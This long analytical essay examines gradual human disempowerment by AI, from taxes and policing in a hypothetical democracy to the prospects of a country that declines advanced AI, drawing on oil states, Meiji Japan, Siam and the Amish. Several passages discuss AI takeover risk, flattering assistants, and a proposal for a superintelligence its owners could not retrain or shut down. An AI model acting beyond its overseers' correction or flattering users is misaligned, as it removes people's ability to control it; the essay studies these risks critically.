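Pensions, land titles and shares are worth something only while a government enforces them. Governments have practical reasons to do so, because they need their citizens' work, taxes, military service and at least grudging consent. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove these reasons one by one. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as machines replace people step by step in the economy, culture and government, without a seizure of power. In this account, people can lose influence without any AI plotting against them, simply because companies, ministries and voters keep choosing machines that work better or cost less.

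### What ties institutions to people

A bakery has to hire bakers and please customers, and most of the customers earn their money working somewhere else. The economy therefore makes roughly what people with money want. If machines did the work, wages would no longer give people this influence. In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine suggest that much of the economy could eventually run in loops without human consumers. For example, mines would supply chip factories, and the chips would go into data centres that design better mines.

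Culture is tied to human interests less obviously, because ideas used to need people to carry them. A belief that stopped its followers from working or having children tended to die out. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes mostly critical of Kulveit and his co-authors, accepts that AI would loosen this constraint. A society whose machines did all the work could adopt a ruinous ideology and still grow richer than its neighbours.

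AI could also produce most of the songs, news and companionship that shape what people want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the trouble would start with culture, because people govern the economy and the state using the values they get from it. As evidence, the paper claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. This claim is more contested than the paper implies. During the 2020 American election, researchers replaced some users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months and found no measurable change in their political attitudes.

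The state has the strongest ties to its people. A government that needs engineers builds universities, and educated people with salaries can then make demands of it. It also needs clerks to carry out its orders and soldiers who stay loyal. Machines could generate the tax revenue, process the forms and protect the government. People would still have votes, but those votes would have no effect unless somebody carried out the result.

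Failure in the economy, culture or the state could spread to the other two. Companies that no longer need workers can spend more on lobbying, and voters who get their opinions from AI companions may elect governments that regulate AI lightly, which speeds up the replacement of workers. But the same links could also protect people. Citizens with political power could tax the machines and spend the money on independent newspapers. The links explain why all three might fail together, but not why any of them would start to fail.

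### One country, from taxes to elections

Suppose a democracy of ten million people raises 100 billion crowns a year, 85 billion of it by taxing what people earn and spend. Over fifteen years, machines take over most jobs. Taxes on people now bring in 40 billion a year and taxes on companies bring in 600 billion, so people provide about 6 percent of the revenue, down from 85 percent. Life is very pleasant in the early years, as the government doubles pensions and pays everyone an income.

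The finance ministry used to defend the school budget by arguing that schools produce engineers who pay taxes. It now forecasts that a power station will pay for itself in three years and that a school never will. The school budget stops growing, although no minister closes any schools. When one party proposes a higher tax on data centres, the companies that build them say they could build the next ones abroad, and the cabinet drops the idea.

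Meanwhile, the police have replaced most of their 30,000 officers with cameras, drones and a thousand supervisors. Crime falls, and voters approve. But a government that wants to clear a square of protesters now needs only a few operators to obey, instead of thousands of officers, some of whom had relatives in the crowd and might have refused. City councils bought the drones to save money on overtime, and nobody planned for them to have this effect.

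Elections continue. Voters ask their AI assistants to explain manifestos that the parties' AI assistants wrote. New ministers find that their staff can't run the department without its software, so they approve hundreds of its recommendations a day. By year twenty, pensions have kept up with the price of food but not with rents, and families who rent are struggling. They call a general strike, but it doesn't disrupt anything. If every citizen refused to pay tax, the state would lose only 6 percent of its revenue. They vote the government out, and its successor faces the same companies, forecasts and software.

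Much of this depends on what voters do while times are good and the state still needs them. In year five, they could have amended the constitution to guarantee the pension and a share of the machines' profits.

### Which oil states are the better guide?

Governments funded by oil already depend less than others on their citizens' work. Moravec used the Gulf states as a hopeful example. He thought a nomadic tradition of sharing had led them to spread the wealth widely within a generation, through free health care, free education and undemanding government jobs. Drago and Laine think oil states are a warning, because a government that gets its money from oil gains little by educating its citizens.

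Resource-rich autocracies differ in how well they serve their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each drew slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each was ruled throughout by an autocrat who had taken power in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

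Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, explain the difference mainly by fear. Oman's rulers faced a left-wing rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win the population over. Saudi Arabia did something similar in 2011, when uprisings were spreading through the Arab world and the king announced about $130 billion of extra spending. This undermines Moravec's explanation, though not his description. As Hertog (2020) wrote, the Gulf monarchies are largely authoritarian and still give their citizens very generous benefits. (*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, claims that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty, which is simply wrong.)

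If rulers are generous because they fear revolt, AI could make generosity unnecessary. Drago and Laine expect surveillance to detect nearly every serious threat to a government and armed drones to defeat any uprising. Oman gives some reason to doubt that benefits would then disappear, since its benefits have lasted for half a century after the rebellion ended. But Oman's rulers could never rule out another rebellion.

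Kuwait also complicates the argument. According to ICWA's *Kuwait*, migrants do nearly all the work there while state subsidies support the citizens. Citizens have the better deal, even though the country depends on the migrants' labour, because employers can replace any migrant from abroad and because citizenship counts for more than usefulness. That is mildly encouraging for people whose labour isn't needed. But the state also decides who is a citizen. In May 2024, Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution, and his government has since withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people.

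Democracies have done better with oil. Norway's oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* names Canada and Denmark as other stable democracies with oil, and reports that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. But Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

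The record therefore supports neither Moravec's optimism nor a general rule that governments neglect people they do not need. Oil revenue has mostly been safe for citizens who could already hold their government to account. Elsewhere, how citizens fared has depended on what the ruler feared. But the comparison with oil probably understates the danger from AI. Norway's government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and still needs Norwegians to provide most of the rest, staff the hospitals and serve in the army. Oil also runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to train its people for other work. Moravec thought it good news that poor countries could attract robot industries because "a trained population will no longer be a requirement", but a government might stop paying for schools for the same reason.

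### Would anyone still be in charge?

Oil states have human rulers, and a state that ran on AI might have them too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the machines' income would go to their human owners, and that governments could tax any wages the machines earned at more than 50 percent. Most citizens could still lose their influence. But presidents and the heads of AI companies seem unlikely to lose theirs, in the paper's view, unless the AIs were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers did not intend. There are only a few dozen such people, and they could ask truthful AIs to warn them if they were losing power. The paper's rough guess is that a future in which everyone loses power to well-aligned AIs is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

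Defenders of the argument reply that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. For example, Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. Critics of this example point out that Parliament took power from English kings by force, beheading one and driving another into exile, which looks more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment.

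Ordinary humans would lose their influence whether it went to a few dozen people or to nobody, so this dispute matters less to them than it seems to. Human rulers would still be somewhat safer, because they need breathable air and have relatives, and citizens can sometimes shame or frighten them.

Ordinary people might also have AIs acting for them. An assistant that read every bill and told each voter how it would affect their rent could be more useful than most lobbyists are today. A commenter quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says the real dispute is whether people would lose power even if everyone had an AI that faithfully represented them and controlled their assets. The commenter thinks Kulveit and his co-authors believe people would.

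Defenders of that view imagine two competing teams of people and AIs. One team tells its AIs to make it as powerful as possible. The other adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge, so it loses. How badly it loses depends on how much the condition slows its growth. If the teams start out equal and the first grows by 30 percent a year while the second grows by 29 percent, the first is only 17 percent larger after twenty years. If human supervision cuts the second team's growth to 15 percent, the first ends up nearly twelve times larger. Supervision might slow the AIs very little if people only set goals and checked results, but it would slow them a great deal if people insisted on approving each decision. Even a large gap would be fatal to the smaller team only if the bigger one could take what it had, and courts exist partly to prevent that.

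A harder problem is whom the AIs would serve. A ministry's AI would presumably be loyal to the ministry. A citizen's assistant might truthfully explain that only drastic government reform would restore the citizen's influence, but refuse to help organise the illegal protests that might bring about that reform.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people could deal with the problem as it emerged, since a slow process gives more warning than a coup. Superintelligent AIs working on alignment would have years to correct small flaws in one another. But the paper also describes a scenario in which the warning fails because people come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. In this scenario, those who object use AI less and fall behind, or adopt the prevailing opinions to feel comfortable using it. Studies show that the popular assistants are unreliable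 about the future, but hardly anyone wants to hear it. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected.

### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) thinks that most accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the public. He objects that Kulveit and his co-authors describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would do nothing about their own decline. He expects people to argue about what AI means, form movements for and against it, and get angry when they feel it is taking away their freedom. He also expects some to defend AI because they are attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for a living. He thinks countries will differ too, and suggests that the European Union's stronger social protections could absorb job losses better than American institutions would.

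He calls one possible result a "social singularity", in which people's expectations of superintelligence cause social upheaval before any superintelligence exists. A forecast of disempowerment could then prove false because people believed it and acted on it.

Jedlička is surely right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but resistance does not always succeed. His main examples of resistance are the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines from 1830. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made breaking machines a capital crime. The Swing rioters had more success. According to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, many farmers were slow to bring the machines back.

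Both governments needed soldiers, and the farmers still needed labourers. Jedlička also mentions the Hollywood writers whose 2023 strike won limits on the use of AI, but they won because studios could not yet make films without them. These examples suggest that people can resist effectively while others still need their work, but they are weak evidence of what would happen once that need ends. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI-run security forces to be able to contain a revolt by then. Jedlička concedes that the process could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

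### Short-sighted governments

People might see the danger and keep putting off action. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that this habit would be the main cause of disempowerment. AI systems that select news that holds attention would keep governments busy with the latest crisis. Officials who plan ahead would move to emergency work or leave. Those who remained would understand less, so they would hand more decisions to AI.

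Sahoo puts this into an equation:

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ(1 − *δD*ₜ − *αU*ₜ),

where *C* is people's capacity to challenge and change AI decisions, *D* is the share of decisions they delegate, and *U* is 1 in a year when they do not use that capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. A government that delegates everything then loses 17 percent of its remaining capacity each year, or half of it in less than four years. In the simulation, recovery becomes impossible after 15 to 20 years. Other values give anything from 8 to 50 years, and formal procedures for contesting decisions only delay the result.

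Nothing in Sahoo's equation can increase capacity (*C*), so the model rules out recovery whatever numbers are chosen. Sahoo nevertheless treats the fact that every version ends the same way as a sign that the conclusion is robust. The model leaves out the corrective feedback that Jedlička asks for, such as a ministry that sees its mistakes and rehires its experts.

The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo calculates that American federal spending on prevention and long-term planning, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. The paper describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. At most, the figures are evidence that emergencies crowd out prevention, and this happened without AI.

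Sahoo's practical suggestions, which do not depend on the simulation, include prevention budgets that governments cannot divert in a crisis and a requirement that people make some important decisions themselves, even if slowly, to stay in practice. Sahoo also warns that appeals procedures that rarely change decisions can reassure the public enough for officials to delegate even more.

### Signs that it is happening

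Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. A rapid shift towards the Saudi pattern would show that a state was becoming less dependent on its people's work, but not that it had stopped serving them. Ireland, for example, has recently raised more than a quarter of its tax revenue from companies, many of them American, and its citizens have not lost control of their government.

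Sahoo proposes counting how often people challenge AI recommendations. A fall in that number could mean that officials have given up or that the recommendations have improved. Tracking what happens when people do object would be more informative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to restore it. People often delegate decisions without losing the power to take them back, so the clearest sign of permanent disempowerment would be a government or an electorate that had the legal right to take a decision back from AI, tried to do so, and repeatedly failed.

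As of late 2026, no country has reported anything like that, and employment figures do not show a general collapse in demand for workers. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often officials overrule AI advice or how many police officers machines have replaced.

The closest thing to a measurement covers individuals rather than economies or governments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that might leave users with a distorted view of reality, lead them to make judgments that were not really their own, or get them to act against their values. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people asked about topics such as relationships, and they became more frequent over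 time.

The study covers one company's users and does not show that any of them lost influence over an employer or a government. Sharma and his colleagues connect their findings to that kind of loss by arguing that workers will compete with teams of people and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If the people in those teams let the AI's judgments replace their own, and the teams still win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values even while humans are nominally doing it. Users also tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others, so a company that trained its models for high ratings could make the problem worse.

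## What would happen to a country that declined advanced AI while great powers adopted it?

A country could try to avoid gradual disempowerment by keeping advanced AI out of its ministries, army and factories, so that its government still needed its citizens. The danger would then come from great powers that had adopted AI.

A refuser is a country that turns down advanced AI, whereas a laggard wants the best AI but has to use something older, weaker or rented. Nearly every country today is a laggard, and much of the advice analysts write for laggards is of little use to a refuser.

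### How far behind are the laggards?

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a good guide to what AI a country can have without anyone's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open ones. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177. The true gap may be larger, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

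Open models lag further behind in computer security than in AI abilities overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind in security in October, compared with an average of four months across all abilities in May. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

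A country that downloads a model also needs computers to run it. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that the software company Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3. Renting a closed model from an American company avoids that expense, but the US government can cut off access. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes the panic among AI thinkers outside the United States when the Trump administration blocked access to Anthropic's Fable.

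Even so, a country that lags in adopting advanced AI is in a far better position than one that refuses it. Suppose the leader's industry doubles in size every year and its followers start with industries of the same size.

| Follower | Leader's advantage after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard on the same path, six months late | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Slow adopter that doubles every two years | 32 times | 1,024 times |
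| Refuser growing 7% a year | 520 times | 271,000 times |
| Refuser growing 3% a year | 760 times | 581,000 times |

If the leader's industry doubles every year, its economy grows by a factor of 1,024 (2¹⁰) in ten years, while an economy growing 3 percent a year grows by a factor of 1.34 (1.03¹⁰). The ratio between the two economies therefore grows about 760-fold. If the leader's economy was already ten times larger, it ends up about 7,600 times larger. The ten years of doubling begin only once industry has reached that pace, and Binder expects the first doubling to take several years.

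These results depend heavily on the leader's growth rate. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in a simulation of the years 2025 to 2045 that adopting AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If a refuser grew at 3 percent a year and a leader of equal initial size grew at 6.8 percent, the leader's economy would be only 1.4 times as large after ten years and about twice as large after twenty, a gap the refuser could tolerate. But if industry eventually doubled every month, the leader would have 64 times as much industry as a country just six months behind.

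A country that lags in AI also has to work to avoid falling further behind. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leader and a follower across thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, copying and slow investment erased the leader's advantage. In others, a modest lead kept growing because better AI sped up AI research, because using AI widely taught the leader how to improve it, or because profits paid for more hardware. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. It also assumes that the follower is trying to compete. A country that declines advanced AI does not copy the leader's AI, learn from using it or earn profits from it, so it gives up these ways of catching up.

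### Weapons, exports and germs

The defences of a country that declined advanced AI would become obsolete, perhaps within a few years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this pace, they imagine compressing the century after 1925 into ten years, which puts the first atomic bomb test in early 1927. A country that had declined every invention since 1925 would still have been flying biplanes when another country tested the bomb.

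Higher military spending would not close the gap. If a country that declined advanced AI spent 5 percent of its output on defence, a leader with 760 times the output could match that spending with less than 0.007 percent of its own.

Criminals could also use AI to attack a country that declined it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn security patches for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the patches, at about $1,000 per attack. The country could protect itself by disconnecting its power stations and banks from the internet, though this would be less convenient. If it stayed connected, it would have to rely on human programmers to defend against AI attacks.

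The country's exports and tax base would also shrink, because foreign machines would make cheaper versions of its cars, software and machine tools. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that laggards have some hope because most factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, competing American AI companies would sell their help to German manufacturers, and local workers would build the new robots in Germany. A country that declined AI would turn that help away, and its manufacturers would have to compete with those that accepted it.

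Suppose exports make up 30 percent of the economy of a country that declined advanced AI, and half of its exporters close. If nothing replaced them, the country would lose 15 percent of its output and about the same share of its tax revenue, just as defence became more expensive. People who grow their own food and build their own houses could survive this, but they would struggle to pay for imported medicines, fuel and spare parts unless foreigners still bought their ore or visited their beaches.

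Some young people would leave a country that declined advanced AI, if richer countries let them in. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built a wall to stop them. West Germany was perhaps twice as rich as East Germany, whereas countries that adopted advanced AI might be hundreds of times richer than one that declined it. The country might therefore have to choose between losing its young people and forcing them to stay, and forcing them to stay would defeat much of the purpose of declining AI.

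Border controls would only partly protect against harm from outside. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had recorded only about 50 deaths from Covid-19 by the end of 2021. It reopened after most of its people had received a vaccine developed by foreign companies. A country that declined advanced AI could also close its border against an engineered disease, but it would then have to stay closed, accept a vaccine designed by AI, or hope that its own scientists could keep up.

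Waste heat from foreign industry would warm a country that declined advanced AI along with every other country. Foreign persuasion could also reach its citizens through broadcasts, relatives abroad and any network it left open. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers democracies particularly vulnerable to mass manipulation, and voters in a democracy could also reverse the decision to decline AI at any election.

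### Japan and the American warships

Japan's military government, the Tokugawa shogunate, limited foreign contact for more than two centuries. In the 1630s it forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. It let Dutch merchants trade from a small artificial island at Nagasaki and kept up some trade with Asian neighbours. The policy lasted because Europe was far away, European powers had easier targets, and a few sailing ships could not conquer a country with so many soldiers.

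The shogunate followed world events through reports it required from the Dutch. In 1842, after learning that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War, it relaxed its order to fire on foreign ships. Ten years later the Dutch warned that an American expedition was on its way. The warning did little good because Japan could not build a modern navy in a year.

Commodore Matthew Perry reached the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers. The United States wanted trade, coal for its ships and decent treatment for shipwrecked whalers. Perry delivered a letter from the president and returned in 1854 with a larger squadron. Japan opened two ports that year. An 1858 treaty opened more ports, restricted Japan's tariffs and exempted Americans from Japanese courts.

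Japan remained independent only by adopting the foreign technology it had resisted. The government that replaced the shogunate in 1868 sent students abroad, hired foreign engineers and bought British warships. In 1905, 52 years after Perry's arrival, Japan's navy destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima.

During those 52 years, an industrial power growing at 3 percent a year would have grown less than fivefold. A leader that doubled every year would grow that much in a little over two years, leaving a country that had refused AI very little time to admit its mistake, change its government and train engineers. It might need fewer engineers, since imported AI could do much of the work. But Japan could buy ships and expertise from several competing countries, while a country that had refused AI might find nobody willing to sell it the AI it needed.

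### Siam between two empires

Siam, now Thailand, was the only country in Southeast Asia that Europeans never colonised. King Mongkut had seen Britain defeat China and take part of Burma, and in 1855 he made a treaty with the British envoy John Bowring without waiting for a war. The treaty limited import duties to 3 percent and put British subjects under their own consul instead of Siamese courts. His son Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, built railways, replaced local lords with salaried officials, introduced conscription and hired European advisers.

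Siam was still weaker than France after these reforms. In July 1893, two French gunboats forced their way past the forts at the mouth of the Chao Phraya river and anchored in Bangkok. Siam gave up its claims east of the Mekong, in what is now Laos, and paid an indemnity. It ceded more land to France in 1904 and 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. By some counts it lost nearly half the territory it had claimed, though it had ruled much of this land only through tributary princes.

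Britain held Burma, west of Siam, and France held Indochina, to the east. Neither wanted the other as a neighbour, so in 1896 they agreed not to send troops into central Siam without each other's consent. That agreement did more than any other to protect Siam, which was not a party to it.

In Burma, location seems to have mattered more than reform. King Mindon built factories and telegraph lines and sent students to Europe, but his kingdom bordered British India and had no equally strong rival to Britain on its other side. When his successor sought closer ties with France, Britain invaded in 1885 and annexed what was left of the country.

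A country that declined AI might also act as a buffer between rival powers and make concessions to both, as Siam did with Britain and France. But a small country would soon run out of territory to cede, and one that rejected AI could not carry out reforms like Chulalongkorn's, which used new technology to strengthen the state. Siam was also lucky that Britain and France stayed roughly equal for decades.

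### Would nuclear weapons be enough?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so most countries that might decline advanced AI could not rely on them. A nuclear-armed country that declined would need to keep enough missiles hidden to retaliate after an attack, and those missiles would have to reach their targets.

Suppose a country that refused advanced AI could launch 100 nuclear warheads at a leading AI power, whose defences had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If the defences stopped 99.9 percent, it would fall below 10 percent. A leader with hundreds of times the refuser's industry could build many interceptors for every warhead, and its sensors might find the refuser's submarines before they fired. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* lists the end of mutual assured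 destruction among the possible effects of AI well short of superintelligence.

Nobody could test a missile defence against a real nuclear attack, and a single hidden flaw could let every warhead through. A leading power that was already rich might not risk losing a city to gain a small country. Nuclear weapons would therefore probably be the strongest protection against invasion for a country that declined AI, at least for some years.

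Nuclear weapons are much less useful against other threats. Nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over lost exports, or over smelters that a neighbour had built on its own land. An AI that had taken over from people might not be deterred by the threat of losing a city, especially if most of its factories were in orbit.

The leader's stronger rivals might also start a war that spread to the refuser. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that countries facing an American monopoly on powerful AI might accept the risk of nuclear war to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that great powers could deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Successful deterrence would give a refuser more time without requiring anything from it, but if deterrence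 failed and nuclear war followed, fallout might reach the refuser.

### Playing one power against another

Analysts have written a lot in 2025 and 2026 about middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, that have some influence but are unlikely to build superintelligence first. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) suggests specialising in part of the AI supply chain, aligning with a superpower, pooling sovereignty with other countries, or using AI from several countries as insurance. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht wants them to build advanced models together. None of these strategies involves going without AI.

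A plan from the research organisation Forethought comes closest to Siam's. It rests on the claim that the United States needs its allies' chips and chip-making equipment to stay ahead of China. Under the plan, the allies should demand access to the best AI in return, and be willing to turn to China if Washington refuses. They could also insist on the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. They should not try to build their own leading models, because catching up would be so hard.

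A country that declined AI could use part of this plan. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, could in principle ban AI at home and sell those machines abroad in exchange for a guarantee of its borders. The bargain would be morally awkward, because the country would be helping to build the technology it feared. It might also be temporary, because a superintelligence might soon work out how to make the machines itself.

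A country with less to sell might ally itself with the power it expected to win. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the ally builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of being met, given that the others were, the wager would succeed about half the time. Even then, the smaller country would have no recourse if its ally later violated its sovereignty.

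Rivalry protects a refuser only until one side wins. Forethought examines what would happen if an economy's growth rate rose with its size, using the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size and *k* sets the pace. With *k* at 0.05, an economy of size 1 reaches 2 after ten years, while one of size 0.5 reaches 0.67, so the larger economy goes from twice to three times the size of the smaller. After 19 years, it is 21 times larger. The formula gives an infinite economy in year 20, so it can apply only for a while.

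The essay is tentative about whether any one country would outgrow the rest of the world combined. The leader would need more than half of world output, which America might reach if AI raised its share as much as industrialisation raised Britain's. It would also have to accept some losses from cutting trade and stop others from copying its technology. The essay treats copying as the most convincing reason to expect laggards to keep up. A country that declined AI would not be copying the technology, so this is reassuring only if that country would rather live among several great powers than alongside one.

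### A promise that the machines would keep

A treaty could forbid great powers from attacking countries that declined AI. Treaties have some force even when a powerful country breaks them. The European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and when Germany invaded in 1914, Britain entered the war partly because of that guarantee. Belgium regained its independence after four years of occupation, but it needed allies that could defeat Germany.

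If a leader became too strong for anyone to defeat, something other than the threat of defeat would have to hold it to the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that developers use to shape how their models behave. Forethought goes further and proposes a superintelligence that would refuse to help its owners crush other countries, however far behind they fell. This would suit a country that declined advanced AI, because it would not need to keep up with anyone. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked, and its neighbours would have less reason to attack its data centres.

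To make the promise binding, however, the leader would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger replacement. This would in effect give the AI permanent military and political power, which Forethought acknowledges might seem insane to Americans. Other countries would also find the arrangement very hard to verify, since they would have to judge whether the AI could win a fight with its own government. And if the AI had a hidden flaw, the country that declined AI would have helped to put it beyond anyone's control.

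Countries that decline advanced AI could instead try to stop superintelligence everywhere. A proposal by eva b on the forum LessWrong describes a coalition of middle powers that would use trade restrictions to press other countries to accept a verified ban. A country that had declined advanced AI could join in good conscience and would lose less than most members. Its trade restrictions would put some pressure on other countries early on, but very little after its exports had collapsed, so the coalition would have to act soon.

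### Countries with nothing to take

Even a poor, remote country might not be left alone. The Americans came to Japan partly because it lay on a useful route across the Pacific and could supply coal. Leicht warns that a dominant power might want a country's land, a military base or some resource, and that a country without economic leverage could do very little to stop it.

Automated industry would also find uses for places that seem worthless now. A country the size of Italy could generate about 12 terawatts if it were covered with solar panels, more than half the power humanity uses. The farmland of a country that declined AI would be safe as long as industry had emptier deserts to build on, or if industry moved to space early. That could last for quite a few doublings of industry, but the country would not control how many.

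A great power run by people would at least have to justify any seizure to its own citizens and allies, and it might want to keep a reputation for decency. These may be better reasons for hope than the country's poverty.

### What the Manchester Compact would guarantee

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027, when Britain chairs the group.

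10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should be used for purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept from bad actors. Britain plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and has offered other countries its AI Security Institute's help.

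A country that declined advanced AI would benefit if this worked. It can't supervise foreign AI, so it depends on the countries that do, and prompt reports of escaped or stolen models would give it time to disconnect its networks. But the institute itself found that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

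None of the four aims gives a country the right to decline AI, protects its borders, or limits how fast its neighbours' industry may grow and heat the planet. A government with perfect control of its AI could meet all four aims and still use that AI to seize a neighbour's port. Human control would mean control by the people who ran the great powers, and citizens of a country that declined AI could not vote for them.

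The compact may also be weak or never exist. G20 declarations are not legally binding, and most countries are not members in their own right. President Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the G20 for a global compact with human oversight and transparency in November 2025, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*, and Burnham was still asking for one a year later.

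A country that intended to refuse advanced AI could still try to add a clause protecting countries that decline it. It would do better to ask in 2027 than later, because the great powers may still want other countries' signatures then and because, in Sytsma's simulations, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small.

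## What has happened to small societies living beside much stronger ones?

Japan stayed independent by adopting foreign technology, and Siam survived between two empires that did not want to share a border. Both were states with armies and millions of subjects. Many smaller societies living beside stronger ones have had far less to bargain with, which makes them more like the people in a left-behind scenario.

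The Amish are Christians who farm and run workshops in North America. The Sentinelese and the Shompen hunt and gather on Indian islands. The Moriori are the first people of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, controlled much of the northern Great Plains until the 1870s.

| Society | What the stronger side wanted | What restrained it | What the weaker side kept | What it lost |
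|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | Taxes, soldiers, children in school | Courts, Congress, public sympathy | Faith, language, farms, a growing population | Self-sufficiency |
| Sentinelese | Very little | A law, patrols, fear of spreading disease | Their island and complete self-rule | Fish and turtles, to poachers |
| Shompen | A site for a port | The same law, which officials can relax | Their way of life, so far | Part of their forest, if the port goes ahead |
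| Moriori | Land and labour | Nothing | Descendants and, much later, an apology | Most of their people, their freedom, nearly all their land |
| Lakota | Gold and farmland | A treaty, for about eight years | Smaller reservations and a legal claim | The Black Hills and the buffalo |

### How the Amish won their exemptions

About 6,000 Amish lived in North America in 1900. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the June 2026 population at 421,200, almost a third more than in 2017. Few outsiders join, but families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of those children join the church as young adults.

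The Amish adopt technology selectively. Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, decides which machines its members may use, largely by considering how a machine would affect the community. Most districts forbid members to own cars, which make it easy to live far apart, but let them pay a neighbour for a lift. Many refuse electricity from the grid but run workshop tools on compressed air from a diesel engine. Some keep a shared telephone in a shed at the end of the lane, where calls won't interrupt meals.

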